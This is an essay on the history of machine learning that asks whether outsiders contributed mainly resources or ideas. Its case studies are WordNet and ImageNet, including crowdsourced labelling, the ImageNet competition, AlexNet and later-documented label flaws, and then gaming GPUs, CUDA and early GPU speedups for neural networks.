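# Outside contributions to machine learning through datasets, hardware and infrastructure

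## What counts as an outsider, a resource and an idea

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve with experience, whereas ordinary programs follow rules a programmer wrote in advance. Several of the resources it uses came from people who were working on something else. These include WordNet, a psychologist's dictionary of concepts; the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first sold for drawing video games; and archives of web pages. Ideas have also come from outside. For example, a psychologist invented the Perceptron, an early machine that learned from examples. Whether outsiders have contributed mostly resources or mostly ideas is a historical question, and answering it requires first defining "outsider", "resource" and "idea".

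### How a neural network learns

*Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), explains the usual approach to machine learning with the example of a phone that must wake when somebody says "Alexa". The phone's microphone records about 44,000 measurements of the sound wave every second, and nobody knows how to write a rule for reliably detecting the word from those numbers. But people recognise the word easily, so they can collect many recordings and mark whether each one contains it. The programmer writes a flexible program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which the textbook compares to knobs. The knobs start at random settings, so the program is useless at first. Training takes a few of the marked recordings, turns each knob slightly in the direction that improves the answers, and repeats this until the answers are good.

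A neural network is a program of this kind. Its units, loosely called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each computes an output from a weighted average of its inputs, and the weights are the knobs. A formula measures the error L in the network's answers. Each step of training replaces each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where the derivative gives the effect of a small change in w on the error and η sets the size of the step. The derivative is hard to find for weights in the middle layers. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a newsletter history of the period, describes the solution, backpropagation. The method starts at the last layer and works out for each connection whether strengthening it would push the network toward the right answer, then uses those results to do the same for the layer before. Since a network can memorise its training examples,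 researchers judge it on a test set held back from training.

The result depends on the method (the design of the network and the rule for adjusting it), the data, and the computing power available to run all those small steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the same three inputs for the most advanced systems. It estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, and datasets about two and a half times a year. Better methods have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year.

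A shortage of one input can hide the value of another. In 1998 the computer scientist Yann LeCun described a document-reading network with 60,000 parameters. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the present boom in 2012, differed little from LeCun's networks in design but had 60 million parameters. According to Understanding AI, LeCun could not have trained a network that large in the early 1990s, because no chip was fast enough and nobody had gathered enough pictures.

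### Outsiders, resources and ideas

An outsider is a person or organisation whose training, institution and purpose were outside machine learning at the time of the contribution. An insider is someone who was working in machine learning, or in a part of it such as computer vision, at that time. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the image dataset ImageNet, was an insider because she was a computer vision researcher, even though she took its categories from WordNet. The label is relative to a field because, as *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) puts it, every insider from one field is an outsider to others. The label can also change over time. A company that makes chips for gamers is an outsider, but it no longer counts as one if it is designing chips for neural networks some years later.

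The test of purpose works poorly for ideas. Anyone who proposes how a machine should learn has an insider's purpose for the length of the project. Frank Rosenblatt, who devised the Perceptron in 1957, was a psychologist, but he built a machine to learn from examples. A strict reading of the definition would exclude nearly every idea from another discipline and guarantee that the count favoured resources. The classification of ideas must therefore rely on training and institution, with purpose noted alongside.

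An enabling resource is data, hardware, software or an institution that makes research possible without specifying how a machine should learn. For example, a researcher can use a chip without accepting its designers' beliefs. An idea is a method, model or principle that specifies how a machine should learn or what it should compute. *Redefining the scientific method* draws a useful distinction between scientific instruments, which are external and can be shared and used by others, and hypothesising, which happens in the head.

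*Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) draws the line elsewhere. It classes 149 of 533 Nobel-winning discoveries as methods or tools, separate from theoretical frameworks. This category includes statistical and computational techniques, so Ronald Fisher's statistics appears among the ten most used tools, alongside the electron microscope and the centrifuge. But in machine learning a statistical technique is an idea, because it specifies what to compute. Using Krauss's figures to argue for resources would therefore count some ideas as resources. Software is hard to classify for a similar reason. A library that multiplies tables of numbers quickly is a resource, but a program that implements a new learning rule also contains an idea.

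Benchmarks are also close to the line between a resource and an idea. A benchmark is a fixed task, with a dataset and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare methods. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, date the first widely used ones to the late 1980s, when a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online and the US defence research agency DARPA funded work that produced a speech-recognition benchmark. Researchers had long split their data into training and test sets, but repeatedly using the same split to rank everyone's methods was new, and it gave them a common problem to organise around. People who build benchmarks therefore have some influence over what a field works on. A benchmark still counts as a resource because it doesn't specify how the machine should learn.

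Repurposing a resource means using it for a purpose its makers did not have in mind, such as training neural networks on gaming chips. Adaptation is the work, usually done by insiders, of making a resource usable for machine learning, such as writing the code that let neural networks run on those chips.

### The claim, and two that resemble it

The claim under test is that, among outsiders' contributions without which a major advance would have failed or come much later, resources outnumber ideas.

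This claim concerns the number of outside contributions that the field could not have done without. The count depends on what one treats as a single contribution. A chip and the system for programming it might be one contribution or two, and so might a mathematical model of the neuron and the learning machine that came after it. A narrow majority would therefore mean little. Even a large majority would not show that a resource was more likely to matter than an idea. If outsiders offered a hundred resources for every idea, most of the contributions that mattered could be resources even if each idea was more likely to matter.

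People often confuse the claim about outsiders with a looser one, that data and hardware mattered more than methods. Hardt and Recht report that many people believe growing datasets, computing power and benchmarks, together with public code, drove recent progress. Even if that is true, the claim about outsiders would be false if insiders had built most of the datasets and machines.

The looser claim is also hard to make precise. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from a better method by how much computing it saves. If the old method needs computing C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For most of the improvements they tested, the gain was small and stayed steady as C grew, and all of these together gave less than a tenfold gain. The exception was the move from the LSTM,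 an older design for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That gain was about eightfold at a modest standard of accuracy and 29-fold at a stricter one, which takes more computing to reach. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their conclusions about large systems are extrapolations. But if the pattern holds, the Transformer's share of the credit isn't fixed, because the gain from it depends on how much computing is used.

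*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because computing power was growing. On a fixed budget, they might have found methods that got more out of small training runs. Taking a resource away could therefore have led to different ideas, and perhaps to the same advance by a different route.

The other loose claim is that outsiders mattered at all, and there is large-scale evidence on this. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analysed nearly 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million patents. They measured the distance between the journals each paper's authors had published in before and the one where the paper appeared. The biomedical papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as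 a random paper to be in the top tenth for citations. Physics papers showed a similar pattern, but patents did not. This is a correlation, as Shi and Evans acknowledge in calling for causal tests, and their data leave out every paper that failed peer review. The result also does not show whether the outsiders brought theories or equipment.

Studies of outsiders raise one difficulty for the main claim. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025), in a review of earlier work, finds that outsiders benefit from useful informal contacts and freedom from a discipline's conventions, but struggle for recognition. *The Social Abduction of Science* describes biomedical fields that outsiders did not enter while a star scientist's former collaborators still had influence over journals or funding. A dataset depends less on acceptance by insiders, since anybody can download it and see whether it helps. Resources might therefore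 outnumber ideas because fields accept them more readily, while good ideas from outside go untried.

That possibility matters for how people use the answer in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and checking that they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines alignment in much the same way and notes that the current emphasis is on behaviour. Alignment researchers who turn to psychologists, lawyers or chip designers have to decide what to ask them for. If outsiders' decisive contributions to machine learning were mostly resources, researchers have some reason to ask for data, tools and equipment before theories.

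### Three questions for every case

Who made the thing? For what purpose, and with whose money? What did insiders have to add before it worked?

The answer to the first question decides whether the maker was an outsider. Its purpose and funding show whether the thing would have existed without machine learning. If gamers paid for a chip, its existence did not depend on the success of neural networks, which did poorly for decades. But such accidents may not be the usual source of useful tools. Krauss looked at the ten tools that scientists used most in Nobel-winning discoveries and found that their inventors had generally run into the limits of an existing instrument and set out to make a better one. Discoveries in other fields followed later. The ten tools were chosen because they succeeded, but they suggest that deliberate toolmaking matters too, alongside lucky repurposing.

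The third question helps avoid giving the supplier credit for the whole result. The Perceptron shows how much this can matter. Rosenblatt built it with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. It read 20-by-20-pixel images through 400 light sensors and sorted them into two classes by a weighted sum, correcting its weights after each mistake. A single layer could not represent complicated patterns. Useful networks needed more layers and an efficient way to train them, and backpropagation, which provided one, became popular only in 1986, almost thirty years after the Perceptron.

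### What "decisive" requires

To call a contribution decisive is to judge what would have happened without it. Technology's Stories' *The Value of Counterfactual Analysis* describes the test as taking A away and seeing whether B still happens. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals*, a University of Turku blog post, argues that historians cannot avoid such judgements, because explaining an event means saying what it depended on, but that direct evidence for them is impossible by definition. Its best example is the economic historian Robert Fogel's 1964 study of American railways. Fogel built a mathematical model of the US economy without the railways and concluded that little would have been different. Records of the railways alone could not have shown this, because the result depends on what else could have carried the goods.

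The post also says to specify exactly what is being changed, and to change only that. "AlexNet without ImageNet" might mean a world with no large collection of labelled pictures, or a world with one half the size. Understanding AI states flatly that AlexNet would have failed without ImageNet, and also without Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Both claims are plausible but untested, and whether the first is true depends a good deal on which of those two worlds the reader has in mind.

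"Much later" also requires a judgement about time. Suppose a resource made training ten times faster. With computing power in the largest runs growing fivefold a year, ordinary growth would make up for the loss of that resource in about seventeen months, which is hardly a decisive delay. But the delay would be longer if the resource contributed to that growth, because computing power would have grown more slowly without it.

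*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examines whether breakthroughs have substitutes. It covers 12,564 influential papers that displaced their own most-cited source, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. Where several papers displaced the same source, the study counted a multiple discovery. Breakthroughs tended to come in such groups. For example, Alonzo Church reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems a year before Alan Turing's better-known version. Li, Lin and Wu conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, while funding and infrastructure shape how and when they arrive. The measure is indirect, and two papers that displace the same source need not be interchangeable. If the conclusion is nevertheless right, few ideas from anyone are decisive, which partly explains why resources outnumber ideas among the decisive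 contributions. The comparison is fair only if resources are also tested for substitutes, because another firm might have made the chip and another scholar the dictionary.

Reiss (2009) argues in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* that historians who use counterfactuals find difference makers, which are not always causes in the philosopher's sense. If a second team was ready with the same invention, the first team's work caused the advance but made little difference to it. The claim about outsiders concerns the difference their work made.

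A case history alone cannot show how much a resource mattered. It records who did what and in which order, and it usually starts from a success and so leaves out resources that nobody used. Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. For example, a researcher can train the same network on a smaller dataset and measure how much worse it performs. Estimating how soon someone else would have built a replacement still requires judgement.

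## From WordNet to ImageNet

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building WordNet, an electronic dictionary, in 1985, largely to study human memory. More than twenty years later, Fei-Fei Li's team used its categories for ImageNet and started attaching photographs to them. This was a new purpose for WordNet, though its makers had hoped early on that computers would use it.

### A dictionary for testing theories of memory

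George Miller, who started WordNet, was one of the founders of cognitive psychology. He thought that the mind stores words in a network of meaning, in which "house" has links to "home", "dwelling" and "structure" (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*). Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) complain in *Introduction to WordNet* that researchers typically illustrated such theories with fifty or a hundred words and left the rest of the language to the reader. They wanted to test the theories on the whole common vocabulary, because it is easy to find words that fit almost any pattern, and so even a long list of examples cannot show that there are no exceptions (Miller, Fellbaum and colleagues, 1988, *WordNet*).

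One of these theories was that memory arranges concepts in a hierarchy. In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian timed people as they judged simple statements. People were quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly, and slowest to confirm that it has skin. Collins and Quillian inferred that memory stores singing with "canary", flying with "bird" and skin with "animal", so people have to move up the hierarchy to find some answers. Later results didn't fit this theory well. For example, people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although both are the same distance from "bird". Many psychologists gave up the theory, but Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy. They suggested that reaction times might reflect how people use words, which need not match how memory arranges their meanings.

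The basic unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one concept. "Board" appears in one synset with "plank" and in another with "committee", and an English speaker can tell from the second word which meaning each synset stands for. Links between synsets represent relations such as "is a part of" and, most importantly for nouns, "is a kind of". The test for this last relation is whether a native speaker would accept the sentence "an x is a kind of y". The branch for the canary is:

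canary → finch → passerine (a perching bird) → bird → vertebrate → animal

Whatever is true of all birds is also true of finches and canaries, so the database needs to record it only once. The editors entered the upward links by hand, and a program added the downward ones. A user could therefore start at "bird" and list its kinds, which is very hard with a printed dictionary. The entry for "tree" gives "plant", but a reader who wants all the trees has to search from A to Z.

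The Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Institute and the James S. McDonnell Foundation paid for the early work on WordNet. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) also lists DARPA, then called the Advanced Research Projects Agency, and the Linguistic Data Consortium as funders. By 1995 the database had more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses, and Miller described it as designed for programs to use.

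That aim was not new. Miller's final report to the Army institute, *Natural Language Access to Intelligent Systems* (1991), covers a contract that began in July 1986. Half of the work was to enlarge the vocabulary of people who used intelligent systems, and the other half was to enlarge the vocabulary the systems could handle. Miller's group first proposed to write definitions in LISP, a programming language, for use inside larger language-understanding programs. This proved too ambitious, so the group built WordNet as a first step. Miller gives the example of a computer that reads one sentence saying something is an attack fighter and another saying its wings are aluminium. The computer can parse both sentences but has no basis for connecting them unless it can look up that a fighter is an airplane and that airplanes have wings.

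Miller was still an outsider to machine learning. He worked in a psychology department, and the programs he had in mind would have used knowledge written down by people rather than learned from examples. But he was not an outsider to computing, and one of his sponsors was paying for a computing tool. The use of WordNet for pictures was unplanned. The other half of the Army contract had tested pictures as a way of teaching words, but verbal definitions brought a particular word to mind more often and faster than pictures did, and Miller's group decided that better pictures were not worth pursuing.

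### How Li's team built ImageNet

Li came to Princeton in January 2007 as an assistant professor of computer science. She became friends with Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist in the next office who had worked on WordNet since 1987. Li already wanted a much larger image dataset. As a doctoral student she had built one with 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and found that vision programs did better with more pictures and more variety. Understanding AI reports that she was also taken with an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. WordNet gave her a list on that scale. She removed the verbs, the adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories.

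*ImageNet*, the 2009 paper by Deng, Dong and colleagues that introduced the dataset, describes how the team collected candidate pictures for each synset. They sent its synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team made more queries by adding the word for a parent concept if that word also appeared in WordNet's definition. For example, the definition of "whippet" mentions both "dog" and "greyhound", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using WordNets that other groups had made for those languages. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average.

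Only about 10% of image search results were correct at the time, so people had to check the candidates. Li first planned to hire undergraduates. Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, a set of slides from 2017, show the calculation that ended this plan. It assumes 40,000 synsets, 10,000 candidates for each, three people checking every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

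This is how long one person would need working without a break, so the difficulty was finding and paying enough people. The project solved this with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. Each worker saw a group of candidate pictures with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or the background was cluttered.

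Workers made mistakes, and they disagreed more about narrow categories than broad ones. Asking for the same number of votes on every picture would have wasted money on easy categories or let errors through on hard ones. The team therefore measured the difficulty of each synset first. At least ten workers voted on each picture in a small random sample, and the team used these votes to calculate the probability that a picture was good after any given combination of votes. For the remaining pictures in the synset, they collected votes only until the probability passed a fixed threshold. Deng and colleagues give these probabilities for two synsets:

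| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.95, a picture of a cat would pass after two yes votes, while a picture of a Burmese cat would still be at 0.90 after three, and the team would have to pay for more. A single no vote nearly rules out a cat but leaves a 23% chance that the picture shows a Burmese cat, presumably because many workers don't know the breed. The method deals well with careless workers, but it treats the consensus of the first voters as the truth, so it cannot catch a mistake that most people make.

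The team had a separate group of people check pictures from 80 synsets at each level of the mammal and vehicle branches, and on average 99.7% were correct. In 2009 ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 synsets, from 12 branches such as mammals, vehicles and fruit. About a fifth of the synsets had very few pictures. Some, such as "vespertilian bat", had few pictures on the web, and others, such as "two-year-old horse", are hard to illustrate. The team hoped to reach 50 million pictures within two years. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 synsets in August 2014. That was well short of the plan but far more than any comparable dataset had.

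### The competition and AlexNet

The dataset attracted little attention at first. Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, told Schwarz that prestige in the field came from building models, and that most people wondered why anyone would find collecting data interesting. In 2010 Li's team started an annual competition to get researchers to use ImageNet. They modelled it on PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that other vision researchers had run since 2005. PASCAL VOC had 20 categories and 19,737 pictures in 2010, while the new contest had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 pictures.

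The organisers picked the first 1,000 synsets at random from those available and then removed the obscure ones. They used WordNet's hierarchy to make sure no category was an ancestor of another, so "dog" and "husky" could not both appear. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures and ran them on 100,000 new ones, whose labels the organisers kept secret. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label was not among a program's five guesses.

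The winner of the 2010 contest had a top-5 error of 28%, and the 2011 winner reduced this to about 25%. Both used support vector machines, which many researchers then preferred to neural networks. In 2012 AlexNet, the first deep neural network in the contest, had an error of about 15%. Its makers had trained it on two gaming graphics chips. By 2016 the best error was 3%, compared with 5.1% for a person who tried the same task.

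Russakovsky told Schwarz that neural networks had lacked data. She had inside knowledge of the contest, but its results alone cannot establish her claim. Every entrant had the same pictures, which for two years did little to improve the older methods. The 2012 result shows that a large network could make better use of the data than its rivals.

### Tiny Images and CIFAR-10

In 2008 the vision researcher Antonio Torralba and two colleagues published 80 Million Tiny Images, another large image collection that started from WordNet. They had sent WordNet's words to image search engines and stored the results at 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody checked the pictures by hand, and Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 25% of those in each synset were clean. Other researchers drew two benchmarks from this collection, CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100.

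CIFAR-10 therefore descends from WordNet, but WordNet contributed very little to it, since anyone could have listed ten common nouns and searched for pictures of them. WordNet would have reached computer vision even if Li had not met Fellbaum, because Torralba's group was using it to collect pictures for Tiny Images at about the same time as Li's.

### What came with the categories

Insults belong in a dictionary because people use them and readers may need to look them up. But if a dataset uses the same words as categories for photographs, they become labels for the people pictured. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, call this inheritance the "WordNet effect". They found pictures in Tiny Images under racial slurs, and its makers withdrew the dataset after the press reported the findings. By then, ImageNet's team had reviewed its 2,832 categories for people and concluded that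 only 158 should stay.

The problem spread to datasets that copied the categories. Tencent ML-Images, a later collection, still had at least 315 classes that ImageNet's team had judged impossible to show in a picture, such as "bad person" and "orphan". WordNet is only part of the cause. Li had already removed intangible nouns, so the builders knew that parts of WordNet did not suit pictures, and they could have filtered the words for people more strictly. Prabhu and Birhane also object that nobody asked the people in the photographs for consent. A different word list would not have avoided that problem, which comes from collecting pictures on the web.

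The dataset also has many wrong labels, some of which come from WordNet's definitions. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, examined the 1,000 competition categories. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, and "tabby" as a cat with a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black". Many cats fit both. WordNet has another "tiger cat" synset, for a South and Central American wildcat, and workers accepted pictures of wildcats and tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on the "tiger cat" training pictures. It classed 57% as tabbies, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. Some of these classifications will be wrong, but the model recognised pictures from the "tiger" category 99% of the time, so the 24% figure is probably close.

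Other categories duplicate each other. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, though people now use the words interchangeably. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but the pictures in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which already have their own class.

The worst case Kisel and colleagues describe is the black-footed ferret, a wild North American species. Their expert checked the pictures for this class in the validation set, the 50,000 pictures that researchers generally use to test models. Only one showed the right animal, and 80% showed domestic ferrets. The synset's synonyms are "black-footed ferret" and plain "ferret", so a worker could reasonably accept a picture of a pet ferret. In related classes, 32% of the pictures were correct for polecats, 44% for weasels and 68% for minks.

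These results are hard to reconcile with the 99.7% precision that ImageNet's makers reported. Russakovsky and colleagues repeated their check on 1,500 competition pictures and found five errors, which is again 99.7% precision. The results differ partly because the two groups asked different questions. The makers asked whether a picture contained the object in its label. A picture of a desk with a computer, a keyboard and a mouse passes this check under any of the four labels, but a program gets no credit for its first guess if it names one of the other three objects. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15 to 21% of the validation pictures show objects from several categories. Expertise may explain the rest of the difference, since people who are not zoologists would probably accept the same ferret pictures that the workers did.

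Several groups had already tried to correct the validation labels, but only a third of the validation pictures got the same label from every group that reviewed them. Within that third, about 94% of the original labels were right. Kisel and colleagues conclude that WordNet may not have been the best foundation, because its definitions are too imprecise. But they also found problems unrelated to WordNet. For example, 797 validation pictures were exact copies of training pictures but had different labels, and every validation picture labeled "canoe" shows a kayak.

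These flaws did little harm in 2012. AlexNet beat the previous year's winner by ten percentage points, all entrants faced the same bad labels, and allowing five guesses reduced the penalty for pictures with several objects. The flaws matter more when the best programs are a point or two apart, because a higher score may only mean that a program has learned the dataset's mistakes.

### Could another word list have served?

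Fei-Fei Li and her student Jia Deng were insiders who built a dataset for their own field. The National Science Foundation and technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, supported them. Insiders also decided to go for scale, devised the voting method and created the competition. Kai Li, a senior Princeton professor who backed the project when few others did, was less clearly an insider. He was an expert in distributed systems and computer architecture, but he was also working on image search.

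WordNet supplied the categories, the search terms, and the definitions that workers read. The team also needed search engines, photographs that the public had put online, and Mechanical Turk, all of which, like WordNet, came from outside machine learning. Biederman's estimate of 30,000 objects, another outside contribution, gave Li a target rather than a resource or an idea about how a machine should learn.

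WordNet had advantages over the alternatives available at the time. One alternative was to let people choose their own labels, as the ESP game did by asking two players to agree on a word for a picture. But players in a hurry tend to type "bird" rather than "sparrow", and a label such as "bank" might mean a river bank or a financial one. WordNet's synsets avoid both problems. A thesaurus was another option, but Miller and colleagues point out that its groupings can be odd. One edition of Roget's puts "pipe" under "Sphericity, Rotundity". Ordinary dictionaries were more promising. In the early 1980s, researchers had used computers to extract hierarchies from dictionaries and found the hierarchies basically consistent, although uneven wording hid some of the links. Someone could probably have made a usable list of objects from dictionaries with a good deal of extra work.

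The competition may not have needed WordNet's hierarchy, which took Miller's group years to build. Deng and colleagues showed that the hierarchy could help classify pictures. They scored a picture for a category such as "dog" by taking the highest score among "dog" and all the breeds below it, and this beat a separate test for each category at nearly every level of the tree. But Li and Deng acknowledged in 2017 that relatively little work had used the hierarchy, and that most projects still trained on the competition's million or so pictures. AlexNet needed a thousand categories with about 1,200 pictures each. The competition's list included two classes for sunglasses, a duplication that a small group choosing a thousand nouns from a dictionary might have avoided, and they could have finished in a few weeks.

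WordNet was therefore probably not strictly necessary for AlexNet, but it saved Li's team a lot of work, and the full ImageNet, with its 22,000 categories, would have been much harder to plan without it. The competition needed millions of photographs and an affordable way to have people check them, and these were harder to replace than WordNet's synsets.

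## Gaming graphics chips and CUDA

The two gaming cards used to train AlexNet came from the chip company Nvidia. They suited the job because drawing a scene and training a neural network both involve applying the same simple arithmetic to a great many numbers. Researchers also needed a way to write non-graphics programs for the cards, which Nvidia provided with its CUDA system.

### Why games and neural networks need the same arithmetic

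A game has to work out a colour for about a million pixels, sixty times a second. Around 2000, game developers began writing small programs, called shaders, that ran once for every pixel. Ian Buck, then working on computer graphics at Stanford University, told the computing news site The Next Platform in 2015 that early shaders had only four to eight instructions. Running eight instructions for each of a million pixels sixty times a second still requires 480 million instructions a second. A graphics chip, or GPU, can calculate most pixels without waiting for their neighbours, so it has many small arithmetic units that work at the same time. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful units, which suit long programs where each step depends on the last.

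Games also multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a triangle has one corner at (0, 0) and the others at (3, 1) and (2, 4). To give it a quarter turn anticlockwise, the chip multiplies a matrix that describes the turn by a matrix with one corner in each column. The corner at (0, 0) stays where it is, so the example leaves it out:

```
  turn        corners      new corners
[ 0  -1 ]  ×  [ 3  2 ]  =  [ -1  -4 ]
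[ 1   0 ]     [ 1  4 ]     [  3   2 ]
```

Each number in the answer comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The top left number is 0×3 + (−1)×1 = −1. The first corner therefore moves from (3, 1) to (−1, 3).

A layer of a neural network does the same thing with different numbers. In this example two neurons each take two inputs. Each row of the first matrix holds one neuron's weights, and each column of the second holds one training example:

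```
  weights       examples      outputs
[ 0.5  -1 ]  ×  [ 3  2 ]  =  [ 0.5  -3 ]
[ 2     1 ]     [ 1  4 ]     [ 7     8 ]
```

The first neuron's output for the first example is 0.5×3 + (−1)×1 = 0.5. AlexNet's neurons then replace any negative number with zero, so the −3 becomes 0. That step is another small program run on every number, much like a shader. Backpropagation also consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

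Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. But the result has a million entries, and the chip can compute each one independently of the others.

Image networks suit graphics chips especially well because they repeat the same multiplications and additions at many positions in a picture. The first of AlexNet's eight layers has 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. It applies every filter at about 3,000 positions, which takes roughly 100 million multiplications per picture.

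### From fixed functions to CUDA

Programmers could not run their own calculations on the first graphics chips, because the makers built each stage of drawing, such as lighting a surface or covering it with a texture, into the circuits. Jon Peddie, an analyst of the graphics industry, describes these designs in *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (2025). His *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (2026) dates the change to about 2001, when programmable shaders arrived. Chip makers added them to make games look more realistic.

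Buck's group at Stanford saw that a shader could also multiply matrices if the programmer set up the job as a drawing task. The programmer stored the two matrices as textures, the images that games wrap around objects. The program then told the chip to draw a shape with one pixel for each number in the answer. At each pixel, the shader read the matching row and column, multiplied their entries in pairs, added the products, and output the total as a colour. The program then read the picture back as a table of numbers.

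By 2003 the group's programs were beating CPUs on a range of tests. But hardly anyone else could write them, because it required understanding both computer graphics and the subject of the program, such as molecular dynamics. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) addressed this with Brook, an extension of the programming language C that let a programmer write a short function and apply it to a long stream of data. Brook's compiler turned this into graphics commands. The group tested Brook on five applications, including matrix arithmetic, image segmentation and ray tracing, and found it up to seven times faster than a CPU. None was a neural network. The Stanford University Graphics Lab listed its goals for Brook as demonstrating general-purpose programming on GPUs, giving developers a useful tool and studying this style of programming. DARPA helped fund the research.

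Buck took the work to Nvidia in 2004 and ran a small team there. Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released the first version in February 2007. The team had asked people in many industries what they wanted, and nobody wanted to learn a new language, even for faster programs. CUDA therefore added very little to C beyond a way to mark functions that should run on the GPU and a way to call them. A programmer who would have split a job into four or eight parts for a CPU could now split it into tens of thousands.

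Nvidia, which mainly sold graphics chips, paid for CUDA out of its profits. It earned less than $450 million in 2007, and The Chip Letter (2025), a newsletter on the history of computing, argues that the cost of CUDA was large enough to matter. Game buyers also contributed by keeping the cards cheap and easy to find. Nvidia made its ordinary gaming cards able to run CUDA, so millions of people who only wanted to play games bought hardware that could also be used for scientific computing.

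The first users of CUDA were in oil and gas, defence and scientific research. Buck described the aim as serving scientists first and programmers "a very distant second". In 2012 the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, then the most powerful in the world, used 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. The Chip Letter says that Nvidia could not have known how important AI would become, but that CUDA was still a sensible bet because so many problems split into parts that can run at the same time. Its examples include fluid dynamics, computational biology and financial modelling.

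Buck's team had not planned for neural networks, but they built CUDA for any calculation of this kind, so using it for neural networks was repurposing only in a weak sense.

### Speed tests from 2004 to 2013

Researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips before CUDA existed. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used a card from ATI, Nvidia's main rival, to run a network that found text in images. They gathered many inputs into one matrix, so a single large multiplication replaced many small ones. The Chip Letter quotes their preliminary result, a 20-fold speedup.

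Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard of Microsoft got a much smaller gain in 2006 with networks that read characters. They first rewrote the filters as matrix multiplications and ran them on a CPU with a well-optimised library, which made training 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as with their original code. A GPU version written in shaders was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original, and so only about a third faster than the improved CPU code. The Chip Letter, like many histories, mentions only the fourfold figure, although that gain came largely from better programming rather than from the chip.

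The gap was wider by 2009, when Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford tested deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Moving data between main memory and the graphics card is slow, so they kept the network's parameters on the card throughout training. For their largest networks, which gave the GPU the most work to do at once, their program ran up to 70 times as fast as one on a dual-core CPU. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks. For sparse coding, another way of learning from unlabelled data, their new algorithm was 5 to 15 times as fast as earlier methods, though some of that gain came from the algorithm rather than the GPU.

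In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, trained plain networks, without filters, to recognise handwritten digits. They mainly changed the hardware. They used ordinary backpropagation, by then more than twenty years old, and added many slightly distorted copies of the training pictures. Their largest network had about 12 million weights. A GPU made training roughly 40 times as fast, and the error rate of 0.35% was the lowest yet on that benchmark. They credited the result to many layers, many neurons, many distorted pictures and graphics cards, and stressed that they had used no new learning rule.

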